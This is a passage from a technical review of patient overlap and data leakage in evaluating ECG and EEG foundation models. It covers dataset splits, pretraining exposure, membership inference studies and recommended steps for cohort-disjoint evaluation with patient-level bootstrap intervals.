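| PTB | 516 | 516 of the 549 PTB recordings |
| St Petersburg INCART | 74 | 74 of the 75 INCART recordings |

ECGBench's *Chapman-Shaoxing (Arrhythmia)* describes the joint release as 45,152 recordings from 45,152 patients, but users cannot check this because the release has no patient identifiers. ECGBench's *Chapman-Shaoxing ECG Database (10,646 patients)* covers an earlier release of the Shaoxing data, which has 10,646 recordings in a different file format. Because the formats differ, file hashes would not match copies of the same recording across the two releases.

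ECGBench describes six of the eight parts of the Challenge data as having one recording per patient, and estimates that only the 590 recordings from PTB and INCART could put the same patient in both the training and test sets. The one-recording-per-patient description is wrong for PTB-XL, because ECGBench's *PTB-XL* lists about 2,900 more recordings than patients. It is also doubtful for Georgia. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* gives 15,738 patients for that collection's 20,672 ECGs, including those the organisers kept hidden, so some patients must have more than one ECG. ECGBench's own split of the Challenge data does not group recordings by patient, so it probably places some PTB-XL patients in both the training and test sets.

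Researchers can repair much of this by comparing signal hashes. The PTB-XL signals in the Challenge data are identical to the originals, so matching hashes can link each one to its original recording and therefore to its patient number. They should use version 1.0.1 of PTB-XL, because the current version leaves out 38 duplicate recordings that the Challenge data still contain. The same approach should work for PTB, in which 113 of the 290 patients have more than one recording, according to ECGBench's *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database*. It cannot recover patient numbers for Georgia or CPSC-Extra, because those datasets were not published separately.

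Patients may also overlap between the hidden validation and test sets of the 2025 Challenge. Its REDS-II collection has 1,979 ECGs from 631 Brazilian patients, about three each, and the organisers used 1,419 for validation and 560 for testing. If they had split the ECGs at random, a test ECG from a patient with three recordings would have had a 92% chance of having another from the same patient in the validation set. The competing teams did not train on the validation data, but they could use their scores on it to choose a model. The median score fell only from 0.279 to 0.275 between the two REDS-II sets, but Reyna and colleagues report a score of 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil, another Brazilian collection. The lower ELSA-Brasil score does not prove that the REDS-II sets share patients, because they also come from the same source, which could explain their similar scores.

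### Two hospitals in one city

Test data from a second hospital may still include patients from the first. The Boston archive of Gow and colleagues contains ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2008 to 2019. The Harvard-Emory ECG Database covers the 1990s to the present and combines ECGs from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston, and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. About 1.8 million of its patients come from Massachusetts General. The two sources therefore cover the same city and many of the same years.

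People may visit both hospitals if they change insurers, need a specialist or go to the nearest emergency department. No published comparison shows how many have done this, so patient overlap between the two collections is possible but unconfirmed. Users of the Boston archive cannot easily check, because its curators have shifted the dates and the ECG files contain no age or sex. The hospitals could check by comparing hashed personal details.

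If 5% of the 161,352 patients in the Beth Israel archive also had an ECG at Massachusetts General, that would be about 8,000 people. The effect on a test score could still be small. If a model is trained on the Massachusetts General data and tested on the Beth Israel archive, shared patients might account for 5% of the test ECGs. If the model is ten percentage points more accurate on those patients, the overlap adds half a point to its overall accuracy. If shared patients are sicker and account for 20% of the test ECGs, it adds two points.

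Training on one hospital's data and testing on the other's can show whether a model works with different equipment, staff and procedures, but it doesn't support a claim that every test patient is new unless someone has compared the two patient lists. The Atlanta part of the Harvard-Emory database is a safer choice for that claim, because far fewer people are likely to have had ECGs in both Boston and Atlanta. ECGBench's index also lists a dataset of 30,933 patients from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital. That hospital is also in Boston and belongs to the same hospital group as Massachusetts General, so its patient list would need the same comparison.

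## When the test patients were in the pretraining archive

A probe's training and test patients can be completely separate even though the encoder was pretrained on all of them. In PACE-ECG, for example, Cavarra and colleagues trained and tested probes on 8,494 heart-attack patients, all from the Beth Israel Deaconess archive they had used for pretraining. They used each patient's first ECG after the attack. To predict death, they trained the probe on about 5,400 of these patients, selected the model on 1,400 and tested it on 1,700.

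Unlike a model tested on a record-wise split, the probe cannot identify a test patient and repeat that person's label, because it was not trained on that label. Any inflation must come through the encoder. The encoder may represent a patient's ECG more accurately if that patient was in its pretraining data, or its output may contain traces of the patient's other recordings or medical reports. Removing shared patients from the probe's test set, as the CAUEEG study did, does not address either possibility.

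### PACE-ECG on three cohorts

Cavarra and colleagues also applied the probes, without further training, to heart-attack patients from the two parts of the Harvard-Emory database. The table gives the AUROCs for four models. The control encoder has the same design and pretraining archive as PACE-ECG, but it was trained to match two altered copies of one ECG instead of two ECGs from one patient. DeepECG-SSL is a larger encoder from another team. The last model had no pretraining.

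| Outcome | Model | Beth Israel | Harvard-Emory, Boston | Harvard-Emory, Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | PACE-ECG | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| Death | Control encoder | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| Death | DeepECG-SSL | 0.773 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
| Death | No pretraining | 0.747 | 0.650 | 0.659 |
| Heart failure | PACE-ECG | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Heart failure | Control encoder | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
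| Heart failure | DeepECG-SSL | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| Heart failure | No pretraining | 0.651 | 0.619 | 0.668 |

For death, PACE-ECG scored highest on the patients in its archive, as we would expect if overlap inflated the score. For heart failure, it scored lowest on them. Neither pattern measures the effect of overlap, because the cohorts differ in other ways. The records show that 36% of the Beth Israel patients died, compared with 14% of the other Boston patients and 18% of the Atlanta patients. The Beth Israel patients are also about five years older, and the length of follow-up varies between the cohorts. The model without pretraining had no archive to overlap with the test set, yet its score for death also fell outside Beth Israel, by about 0.09 to 0.10.

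Comparing two models on the same cohort avoids some of these problems. In predicting death, PACE-ECG led the control encoder by 0.039 at Beth Israel, 0.049 in the other Boston cohort and 0.059 in Atlanta. For heart failure, its leads were 0.049, 0.068 and 0.068. If matching ECGs from the same patient had given PACE-ECG a large extra advantage on patients seen in pretraining, its lead should have been greatest at Beth Israel. It was smallest there, which is some evidence against a large effect of the matching. The comparison cannot detect inflation that both encoders share, since both trained on the same archive.

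The Atlanta cohort is the safer external test, because the two Boston hospitals may share patients. The 100% overlap at Beth Israel may overstate how many test patients the encoder trained on, because the method, as Cavarra and colleagues describe it, would not train on patients without two ECGs within 60 days of each other.

### Three kinds of exposure

What an encoder can carry over about a test patient depends on what accompanied that patient's signals in pretraining.

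| Pretraining data from the test patients | What the encoder can carry over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signals alone | The person's usual waveform, and sometimes traces of their other recordings | LaBraM, an EEG encoder |
| Signals with clinical reports | Findings and diagnoses in the text, including later ones | An encoder trained on the test patients' discharge summaries |
| Signals with labels | The answers to the test | BIOT, an EEG encoder tested on seizures |

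PACE-ECG does not fit neatly into one row because it learns to match recordings and also to predict seven waveform measurements and two labels taken from the ECG report's text, one for atrial fibrillation and one for signs related to a heart attack. Neither label is the outcome in the later test, but both conditions are related to death and heart failure.

The timing of a report also matters. A machine-written ECG report is available almost as soon as the recording, so a hospital could use the same kind of information for a new patient. But a discharge summary is written at the end of the stay and may name a diagnosis that nobody had made when the ECG was taken.

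### Does pretraining without labels leak anything?

Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer…*, argue that exposure to signals alone is harmless because pretraining without labels "does not leak any information about the downstream tasks". Their encoder, RELAY, divides each lead into 20 short segments, which a clustering method sorts by shape. The network then learns to predict the clusters of hidden segments from the visible ones.

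The test labels cannot reach the encoder this way, but a test can be biased without them. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2022) shows this for much simpler methods that researchers often apply to a whole dataset before cross-validation, such as rescaling features or keeping only those that vary most. These methods don't use the labels, but they can bias the estimated error in either direction because the test cases have influenced how the features are calculated. An encoder also calculates features, but it is far more complex, so the size of the bias in the paper's examples does not carry over.

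A simple model shows how an encoder could inflate a score without labels. Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in both diseased and healthy patients, and that the two averages are Δ apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Let Δ be 1.1 and σ² be 1 for patients in the archive. The AUROC is then 0.78. If the encoder describes new patients less precisely, so that σ² rises to 1.2, their AUROC is 0.76. The inflation is 0.02, although the encoder never had a diagnosis for anyone. Whether real encoders are less precise for new patients is an empirical question.

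Coppola and colleagues also cite a survey of pretraining for medical images, which they say found no tangible benefit from using the same data for pretraining and later training. That would suggest the effect was small in the studies surveyed, but it would not rule the effect out.

They do not need the argument for their own results, because they state that they kept all test partitions out of pretraining. The dataset sizes in the paper do not confirm this. The paper gives the size of the pretraining set as 9.2 million ECGs, and the full source datasets, including their test partitions, contain 9.21 million. The 9.2 million figure may be the total before the test partitions were excluded.

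Coppola and colleagues used labels for one part of RELAY's development, which was choosing when to stop pretraining. They did this by testing the encoder on a labelled set of ECGs with six diagnoses. The set came from outside the evaluation benchmarks, so this choice did not leak test labels. A team that used its test patients for this choice would leak their labels, even if the pretraining itself used none.

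### Matching recordings from the same patient

An encoder can also pick up information about a patient's future from signals alone if it is trained to give similar outputs for recordings from the same patient. Suppose a feature is 0 in a normal-looking ECG and 1 in an ECG with clear signs of heart failure. A patient's first ECG after a heart attack has the value 0, and another taken five weeks later has the value 1. An encoder that had memorised this pair might give both ECGs an output of about 0.5. For a new patient with the same first ECG, the output would stay at 0. A probe that flags everything above 0.25 would then catch the known patient but miss the new one.

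PACE-ECG's design makes this possible, because its 60-day window can pair the ECG used for prediction with a later one. The encoder might also learn something legitimate from such pairs. If a faint change in the first ECG often precedes heart failure, the encoder could learn to detect it in any patient. Performance is inflated only by the part of the gain that depends on having trained on the test patient.

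PACE-ECG probably has limited capacity to memorise individual patients. It has about 2.2 million parameters for 161,352 patients, or roughly 14 per patient, while DeepECG-SSL has 90.4 million parameters in total. But parameter count is only a crude guide, and PACE-ECG could train on each pair up to 50 times. Cavarra and colleagues acknowledge that matching may preserve a patient's stable identity as well as clinically relevant physiology, and that their tests do not separate the two.

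### Reports and discharge summaries

*MS-ECG-FM* pretrains an encoder by matching ECGs to five kinds of clinical text, including ECG reports, chest X-ray reports and discharge summaries. Training moves the encoder's output for each ECG closer to the output for its own report and further from the outputs for other reports. If an ECG shows no visible sign of a diagnosis in the report, the encoder can still improve the match by memorising the patient.

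The study also trained encoders on one kind of text at a time. On diagnosis codes from the Beth Israel archive, the encoder trained on discharge summaries had an AUROC of 0.805 for high blood potassium, compared with 0.769 for the one trained on machine-written ECG reports. For anaemia, the figures were 0.734 and 0.708. The test ECGs were not in pretraining, so these gains are not due to memorised test reports. They suggest that an encoder can learn from discharge summaries about conditions that ECG reports seldom mention. If pretraining had included the test patients' summaries, the encoder could have learned those patients' own diagnoses. That would be close to training on the test labels, because the labels are diagnosis codes that describe much the same hospital stays.

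To prevent this overlap, the researchers pretrained only on the 720,102 ECGs in the training part of the archive, about 90% of the total. They also left three competing encoders, MERL, D-BETA and MELP, out of the comparison on Beth Israel patients, because all three had pretrained on the full 800,035 ECGs. They compared those encoders with their own only on data from other hospitals. The omitted comparison would have been of little use, because the overlap would have favoured the competitors.

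### Pretraining with and without PTB-XL

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct ECG evidence in *ECG-Soup*. They pretrained their encoders both with and without PTB-XL, the German collection they later used for testing. In pretraining, the network learned to reconstruct hidden parts of each ECG, without labels. The full archive had 400,365 ECGs, of which 21,837 (5.5%) came from PTB-XL.

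One of their encoders was pretrained with and without PTB-XL, then frozen and used to classify heart rhythms. The AUROC averaged over the 12 rhythms was 0.967 with PTB-XL and 0.970 without it. A second version of AUROC, computed by ranking the possible labels within each ECG, was 0.957 with PTB-XL and 0.956 without it. Including the test patients in pretraining therefore brought no clear benefit.

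This is reassuring for signals alone, but it covers an easy case. A heart rhythm is usually visible in the ECG itself, and an AUROC of 0.97 leaves little room for inflation. There is much more room when predicting death or future heart failure, and the patient's other recordings are more likely to be informative. The smaller archive may also have included some PTB-XL patients, because it still contained the PTB collection, which may share patients with PTB-XL.

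Nguyen and colleagues also removed the patients who trained the classifier, because they removed PTB-XL as a whole. This differs from the situation in a hospital that pretrains an encoder on its own archive:

| Situation | Probe's training patients in the archive | Tested patients in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| PACE-ECG at Beth Israel | Yes | Yes |
| *ECG-Soup* with PTB-XL | Yes | Yes |
| *ECG-Soup* without PTB-XL | No | No |
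| A hospital using its own encoder on new patients | Yes | No |

The last row could give worse results than either *ECG-Soup* test. The probe may learn to rely on details that the encoder captures precisely only for patients in the archive. It would then do well on test patients from the archive, but those details would be less reliable for new patients.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

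To measure the inflation, researchers need to pretrain at least twice and change only whether the test patients are in the archive. Removing them without replacement would also make the archive smaller, which could weaken the encoder by itself. A crossed design avoids this:

1. Choose two random groups of test patients, A and B, with the same number of patients and ECGs.
2. Pretrain one encoder on the rest of the archive plus A, and another on the rest plus B. Use the same settings and number of training steps.
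3. Train the same kind of probe on each encoder, using the same labelled patients from the shared part of the archive.
4. Score both models on both groups.

Each test patient is then familiar to one encoder and new to the other. The table gives invented AUROCs.

| Encoder | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with A | 0.792 | 0.770 |
| Pretrained with B | 0.780 | 0.778 |

Familiarity adds 0.012 in group A and 0.008 in group B, so the average inflation is 0.010. A researcher who had trained only the first encoder would have found a gap of 0.022 between familiar and new patients, but more than half of that gap arises because group A is easier to predict.

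Detecting an effect this small requires many patients. With 1,700 test patients, of whom 36% die, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.79 is about 0.012. Scoring the same patients with both encoders reduces the standard error of the difference in AUROC, but two training runs also differ by chance, so researchers should repeat the pretraining with several random starts. This may be practical, since Cavarra and colleagues trained PACE-ECG on a single consumer graphics card. Running the experiment with signals alone, with discharge summaries and with labels would show how much each kind of exposure adds.

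### An audit of EEG encoders

Most teams compare their model with encoders trained by others, possibly on the test data. In *NeurDuo-EEG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the pretraining data of seven EEG encoders, including their own, against five test datasets. They distinguish corpus overlap, where the pretraining data included the test dataset itself, from domain overlap, where it included a different dataset of the same type, such as other overnight sleep recordings.

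Of the 35 combinations of encoder and dataset, two had corpus overlap and nine had only domain overlap. Wang and colleagues regard domain overlap as an ordinary benefit of pretraining, which is reasonable because a hospital can also train on other people's sleep recordings before it analyses a new patient's. But domain overlap limits what a test shows about unfamiliar kinds of recording.

LaBraM's pretraining data included a dataset of 26 people using a brain-controlled speller. The task is to detect the brain's response when the speller shows a wrong choice. LaBraM pretrained without labels, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it had most likely used the signals of the ten test participants. Its AUROC was still 0.546, below two encoders without this overlap (0.600 and 0.604) and a conventional method without any pretraining (0.623). The overlap may have raised LaBraM's score, but we cannot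 tell without a version pretrained on other data.

The other case is BIOT, tested on seizure detection in the CHB-MIT database. The version Wang and colleagues used had been trained on seizure labels from folders chb01 to chb20, which are 20 of the 24 folders in the test. The test has 117,553 units of 30 seconds each, and 0.456% of them contain seizure activity. The 20 folders contain 88.6% of all units and 87.1% of those with seizure activity, or about 467 of 536.

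Even so, BIOT did not do especially well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder on the training folders and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision. A random ranking would score about 0.005. With 15 EEG channels, BIOT scored 0.208, the best of the six older encoders, but a conventional method scored 0.285 and the versions of NeurDuo-EEG scored 0.392 to 0.471. With two channels, BIOT fell to 0.124, behind three of the other older encoders. Fine-tuning may have erased much of what BIOT had learned from the labels.

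The choice of measure affects how much such exposure can help. Wang and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical model given only which recordings contain a seizure, not when it occurs, would have an AUROC of 0.905 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.024. An encoder that had memorised which recordings contain seizures could therefore have an excellent AUROC yet be unable to find a seizure within a recording.

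In this study, any inflation from corpus overlap helped the competing models, so it would make NeurDuo-EEG's lead look smaller than it is. Overlap is a more serious problem when the new model was trained on the test patients' data, because it could then exaggerate that model's performance.

The audit also covers the child with two CHB-MIT folders. Wang and colleagues had divided the data by folder, so this child was in both the training and test data in two of their five rounds. They removed the child's test units from those rounds and recalculated every score. No score changed by more than 0.018. The score for one version of NeurDuo-EEG fell from 0.413 to 0.409, and the score for another rose from 0.471 to 0.476.

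### Keeping the test datasets out

A team that pretrains its own encoder can avoid overlap between its pretraining and test data by reserving whole datasets for testing. In *HEART*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2026) pretrained on about 1.29 million ECGs from 442,000 patients in five collections, including the Beth Israel archive and UK Biobank. They tested on two collections they had not used in pretraining, PTB-XL and the Chinese collection CPSC2018. The pretraining and test collections come from different countries, so few if any patients are likely to be in both.

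Excluding PTB-XL and CPSC2018 left out very little training data. Together they have about 28,000 ECGs, which would have enlarged the archive by only about 2%. With a frozen encoder, HEART beat the strongest competitor that Song and colleagues ran themselves by 6.76 AUROC points on two PTB-XL tasks, classifying waveform shapes and classifying rhythms. Corpus overlap in HEART's own pretraining cannot explain this lead.

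Reserving whole datasets is harder for tasks that need linked hospital records. PTB-XL, for example, has no records of later deaths or hospital stays, so it cannot replace the Beth Israel archive for predicting death after a heart attack. For such tasks, researchers can exclude only the test patients from pretraining, if they choose those patients beforehand and publish an exclusion list.

### Encoders with undisclosed training data

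If developers do not disclose an encoder's training data, outsiders can try to work out whether it included a particular person's data. This is called membership inference, and it relies on models often behaving differently on data they were trained on. For example, an encoder that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of ECGs may do so more accurately for ECGs from its training set. The outsiders calculate a score for each person and label everyone above a threshold as part of the training set.

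Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested this on four types of encoder and five public ECG datasets. They trained each encoder on one dataset and drew the non-members from the others. In the strongest attack, they could read the encoder's outputs and already knew some of the members. They measured how close each remaining person's outputs were to those of the known members, and set the threshold to flag a nominal 1% of non-members. The table gives the results for SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of an ECG, and the masked transformer, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts.

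| Training dataset | SimCLR: AUROC | SimCLR: members found | Masked transformer: AUROC | Masked transformer: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 1.000 | 100% | 0.610 | 29% |
| CHFDB | 1.000 | 100% | 0.550 | 14% |
| LTDB | 0.750 | 67% | 0.510 | 0% |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 0.680 | 35% | 0.540 | 13% |
| SHAREE | 0.690 | 26% | 0.520 | 6% |

The perfect scores do not prove that SimCLR memorised individuals, because all the members come from one dataset and all the non-members from others. The attack could be separating the two groups by equipment or type of patient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One way to check would be to repeat the attack on an encoder trained on none of the five datasets. If the attack still separated the groups, it would be detecting differences between datasets rather than membership.

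The 1% rate is also unreliable in small datasets. The study treats the 48 recordings in the MIT-BIH database as 48 people and uses equal numbers of members and non-members. Even if all 48 non-members were in one test, a single false alarm would produce a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

A negative result is even less informative. A weaker attack that used only a reconstruction score had an AUROC of 0.490 against one encoder trained on SHAREE, and at the chosen threshold it found none of the members, although all of them had been in the training data.

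Membership inference works better for a group than for one person. Suppose an attack flags 26% of members and 1% of non-members, and a researcher applies it to 1,000 test patients. If none of them were in the pretraining archive, it should flag about 10. If 100 were, it should flag about 35, and if all were, about 260. From a count well above 10, the researcher could conclude that the archive probably included some test patients, without knowing which ones. The researcher needs a reliable false-alarm rate, measured on comparable people who were certainly not in the archive, such as patients whose first ECG at the same hospital was taken after the encoder's release. Changes in equipment over time could still distort the comparison.

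Some individuals may be much easier to detect than the average suggests. The Chinese news article *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险* (赵, 2026) describes a study that Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues published in *Nature* on 24 June 2026. They used seven large clinical datasets, including medical images, ECGs and health records, and could identify some contributors almost without error. People with rare diseases and members of ethnic minorities were among those at higher risk. Attacks also became more successful as models grew larger, so an average result from a small encoder may understate the risk that a large one poses to an unusual patient.

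Even a correct result would show only that a test patient's data were in the archive. It would not show whether the data came with reports or labels, whether they changed the prediction, or how much they inflated the reported performance. A developer could disclose which patients were in the training data and whether their reports or labels were included, but finding out whether a patient's data changed the prediction requires a comparison with an encoder that was not trained on that patient.

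## Building and reporting a cohort-disjoint evaluation

An evaluation is cohort-disjoint if no test patient contributed data to pretraining, training, tuning or model selection. Any hospital with reliable patient identifiers can run one. The order of the steps matters because several of them calculate something from all the available data, and running one of these before the test patients are set aside can carry information about those patients into the model.

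### The steps in order

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects a weakly pumping heart from the ECGs of people it has never treated.

1. State the intended use in writing. A model for returning patients would need a split by date instead of the one below. A team that decides this after seeing the scores can pick whichever use flatters the model.
2. Merge patient numbers that belong to one person, and look for copied recordings. If the team first puts a random 15% of the numbers in the test set, someone with two numbers has about a one in four chance of being on both sides (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255).
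3. Choose the test patients and save the list. A team that draws a new test set after a disappointing result is choosing its patients by their scores.
4. Remove the test patients' signals, reports and labels from the pretraining data. If pretraining comes first, the team has to repeat it or find other test patients.
5. Cut the recordings into segments, which stay in their patient's group. Cutting first and then dividing the segments at random puts the same patients on both sides, as in the heartbeat comparison by Li and colleagues.
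6. Fill gaps and normalise the signals with averages from the training patients only. Otherwise the test patients influence the numbers that the model receives.
7. Select features on the training patients. Selection on all patients can produce a high score from pure noise.
8. Oversample rare diagnoses within the training set. If this comes before the split, copies or blends of test recordings can end up in the training data.
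9. Tune the model on separate validation patients, then score the test patients once. Tuning on the test patients selects the settings that happen to suit them.

Some data preparation is safe before or after the data are split. Wilimitis and Walsh place basic cleaning, such as converting data types, before cross-validation. Rescaling each ECG by its own average is also safe because it uses no other patient's data.

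*Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis* follows this order on PTB-XL. The researchers calculated each lead's average and spread from the 17,084 training recordings alone. They set every threshold and made every model choice on 2,146 validation recordings before looking at the 2,158 test recordings.

Researchers can keep test patients out of pretraining and still pretrain on most of their data. *CardioLoom* (2026) draws on a Chinese archive of 3,559,279 ECGs from 1,558,654 patients. It uses 2,837,962 ECGs to pretrain the encoder and monitor its progress, and 721,317 to train, validate and test diagnostic models. These counts add up to the whole archive, so no ECG seems to have served both purposes.

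The patient counts are also consistent with a split by patient. Pretraining and its monitoring used 1,324,856 patients, which leaves 233,798 for the diagnostic models if no patient is in both groups. The 35,049 test patients are 15.0% of those remaining patients, and their ECGs are 15.0% of the remaining ECGs. The test ECGs make up only 3% of the archive, so excluding them alone would hardly have reduced the pretraining data.

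### Assigning patients by a hash

The hashes that hospitals can use to find shared patients can also divide patients into groups. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, used them this way on the Boston archive for a study of what an ECG encoder has learned. They treated the hash of each patient number as a number, divided it by 10,000 and put the patient in the evaluation group if the remainder was below 1,500, which is true for about 15% of patients. A hospital could extend the rule as follows:

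1. Write each patient number in one fixed format, after merging duplicates, and add a phrase that stays the same throughout the study.
2. Hash the result with a standard function such as SHA-256.
3. Divide the hash by 10,000 and keep the remainder.
4. Assign remainders from 0 to 1,499 to the test group and those from 1,500 to 2,499 to the validation group. All other patients go to the training group, which also supplies the pretraining data.

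If a hash of the patient number determines the group, a patient who returns next year will land in the same group, and several teams at the hospital can reserve the same test patients without exchanging lists, as long as they use the same hash function. Python's built-in hash of a text string changes between sessions by default. Its hash of an ordinary integer patient number is the number itself, so the remainder after dividing by 10,000 would be the last four digits, which is a problem if those digits depend on where or when the patient registered.

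Hashing gives the right proportions only on average. For the 161,352 patients in the Boston archive, the test group would have about 24,200 people, give or take 300. But if only 20 patients have a certain diagnosis, there is a 4% chance that the test group includes none of them and an 18% chance that it includes at most one.

After the split, Duan and colleagues drew ECGs with the rarest diagnoses first within each group, up to 12,000 per diagnosis and two per patient, and filled the remaining places at random. This gave 150,000 training ECGs and about 15,000 for evaluation. Rare diagnoses are more common in this sample than in the hospital, so a model's precision on the sample would not apply to ordinary patients.

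The hash also covers only the parts that Duan and colleagues trained. They used a pretrained encoder, and no later split can remove patients from its training data.

### Balancing rare diagnoses in PTB-XL

Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, balanced the diagnoses during the split itself. Their method produced the ten recommended folds:

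1. Collect the labels from all of a patient's ECGs in one list, and add the patient's sex and age group.
2. Find the rarest label among the patients who do not yet have a fold.
3. Take the patients with that label one at a time. Put all of a patient's ECGs in the fold that most needs the label, and settle ties by balancing the sizes of the folds.
4. Repeat with the next rarest label until every patient has a fold.

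The method starts with the rarest labels because they are the hardest to balance later, whereas common diagnoses supply enough patients to even out the folds. Folds 9 and 10, meant for validation and testing, include only patients whose ECGs were all certainly checked by a human. Such a check is certain for 73.7% of the ECGs.

This rule makes the test labels more reliable, but it may change which patients are in the test set. A patient with many ECGs is less likely to have had all of them checked. Automatic reports also became more common towards the end of the collection period, so folds 9 and 10 probably contain more patients from the earlier years.

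Even a well-balanced split can leave very few test cases for a rare label. *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate ECG encoders, lists the number of cases per label. The 79 ECGs with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome are divided almost perfectly, with 64 for training, 7 for validation and 8 for testing. For one type of heart attack, the test fold has only two cases.

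Wagner and colleagues also list how many ECGs each patient has: 16,758 patients have one, 1,604 have two, 348 have three and 175 have four to ten. With a random 80/20 split, 20% of test ECGs would therefore have had another ECG from the same patient in the training set, which is near the top of the 13% to 22% range that the totals alone allowed.

### Repairing a split after finding overlap

If a team finds shared patients only after training, it can drop them from the test set or remove them from the training data and retrain. Dropping them from the test set takes minutes, but the remaining test patients may not represent the hospital's patients.

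Dropping shared patients from the test set after a random split mostly removes patients with many ECGs. In the Boston archive, this would leave only about 9% of the test ECGs. Since 7.2% of all ECGs come from patients with just one, about four fifths of the remaining test ECGs would come from such patients.

EchoNext, a collection of 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University's hospital in New York, suggests that patients with many ECGs are sicker. Its labels come from ultrasound scans of the heart. The training set has 72,475 ECGs from 26,218 patients, while the test set has only each patient's latest ECG. According to Berger and colleagues' counts, 52% of the training ECGs are labelled as structural heart disease, compared with 43% of the test ECGs. We would expect this difference if sicker patients had more ECGs, but it could also arise because patients' latest ECGs differ from their earlier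 ones.

In an invented example of how dropping patients can affect a score, a model detects 80% of diseased cases and correctly identifies 90% of healthy ones. These rates are the same for patients who also appear in the training data and those who don't, so overlap has not inflated the model's performance.

| Test set | ECGs | With the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
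| All patients | 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,120 | 860 | 57% |
| Shared patients | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 140 | 77% |
| After dropping them | 8,000 | 800 | 640 | 720 | 47% |

Precision falls by ten points only because the disease is rarer among the remaining patients. A reader could easily mistake this drop for the removal of inflation from patient overlap. The team has also lost 43% of its diseased cases, so its estimate of sensitivity is less certain. It should therefore report how many patients it dropped, how many of them were diseased, and how many ECGs they had.

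Retraining without the shared patients keeps the test population intact, but the team has to repeat every stage that used those patients, including feature selection, tuning and, if necessary, pretraining. To measure the inflation, the team should also replace the removed recordings with other patients' recordings, as Hendel did, so that the training set stays the same size. If another team built the encoder and will not retrain it, the hospital can only drop the shared patients from the test set or recruit new patients for it.

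### Uncertainty when patients have several recordings

A patient-wise test set may still contain several recordings per patient, so its effective sample size is smaller than the number of recordings. The divisor in the earlier formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect, where ρ measures how strongly the model's errors are correlated across recordings from the same patient.

With five recordings per patient and a within-patient correlation of ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. A test set of 10,000 recordings then gives about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. If accuracy is 80%, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.4 percentage points, instead of the ±0.8 calculated by treating all the recordings as independent.

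When patients have different numbers of recordings and every recording counts equally in the score, m should be calculated by squaring each patient's number of recordings, adding the squares, and dividing by the total number of recordings. In PTB-XL, this gives 1.39, compared with a plain average of 1.16 recordings per patient. The difference would be larger in an archive where a few patients have hundreds of ECGs.

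Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can avoid the formula by resampling patients, a method called the patient-level bootstrap:

1. Draw as many patients from the test set as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the recordings of each patient drawn, and include them twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the score. To compare two models, score both on the same draw and record the difference.
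4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Duan and colleagues resampled patients in this way. Berger and colleagues describe drawing 1,000 resamples of "the test set", which may mean they resampled individual ECGs. Resampling ECGs is the same as resampling patients where they kept one test ECG per patient, but their data for predicting heart failure within a year have 426,081 ECGs from 46,694 patients, or about nine per patient. If ρ is 0.6, intervals from resampling those ECGs would need to be about 2.4 times wider.

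The published intervals for heart failure are at most about 0.01 wide. Even after this correction, a lead of 0.83 over 0.78 would be clear, but a lead of 0.83 over 0.82 might not be.

A simpler solution is to use one ECG per patient, chosen by a fixed rule. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used each patient's earliest eligible recording in *ECG-LabWAS*, which tested whether an ECG can reveal abnormal blood results. EchoNext's curators kept the latest, and Berger and colleagues chose one at random for their tests of pressures inside the heart. The earliest ECG best represents a first visit, while random selection covers a broader range of disease stages.

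Choosing the ECG with the highest score would be misleading. If the model wrongly flags 5% of healthy ECGs, and its errors are independent, a healthy person with ten ECGs has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. Patients with many ECGs would then look sicker simply because the model had more chances to flag them.

### Intervals, rare labels and a random encoder

Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers that introduced methods for pretraining ECG encoders. Twelve reported no confidence intervals for their main results, and ten reported no results for individual diagnoses. Most headline scores were macro-AUROCs, which, like macro-F1, weight rare and common labels equally.

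Berger and colleagues tested five pretrained encoders and found that rare labels can change the ranking. On PTB-XL's 19 labels for the shape of the ECG, MERL came first with 0.853 and KED second with 0.851. After they removed the four labels with fewer than ten test cases, KED led with 0.862 and MERL fell to third with 0.847. The intervals for the two encoders overlap in both versions, so neither ranking is firm. They recommend leaving out labels this rare, reporting each diagnosis separately and comparing models on the same resamples.

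They also propose a baseline that is especially useful when patients may overlap with the pretraining data. It is an encoder with random weights followed by an ordinary trained probe, so the encoder cannot have memorised any patients. If a pretrained encoder scores only slightly higher, memorised patients cannot account for much of its score, unless pretraining made the encoder worse for new patients.

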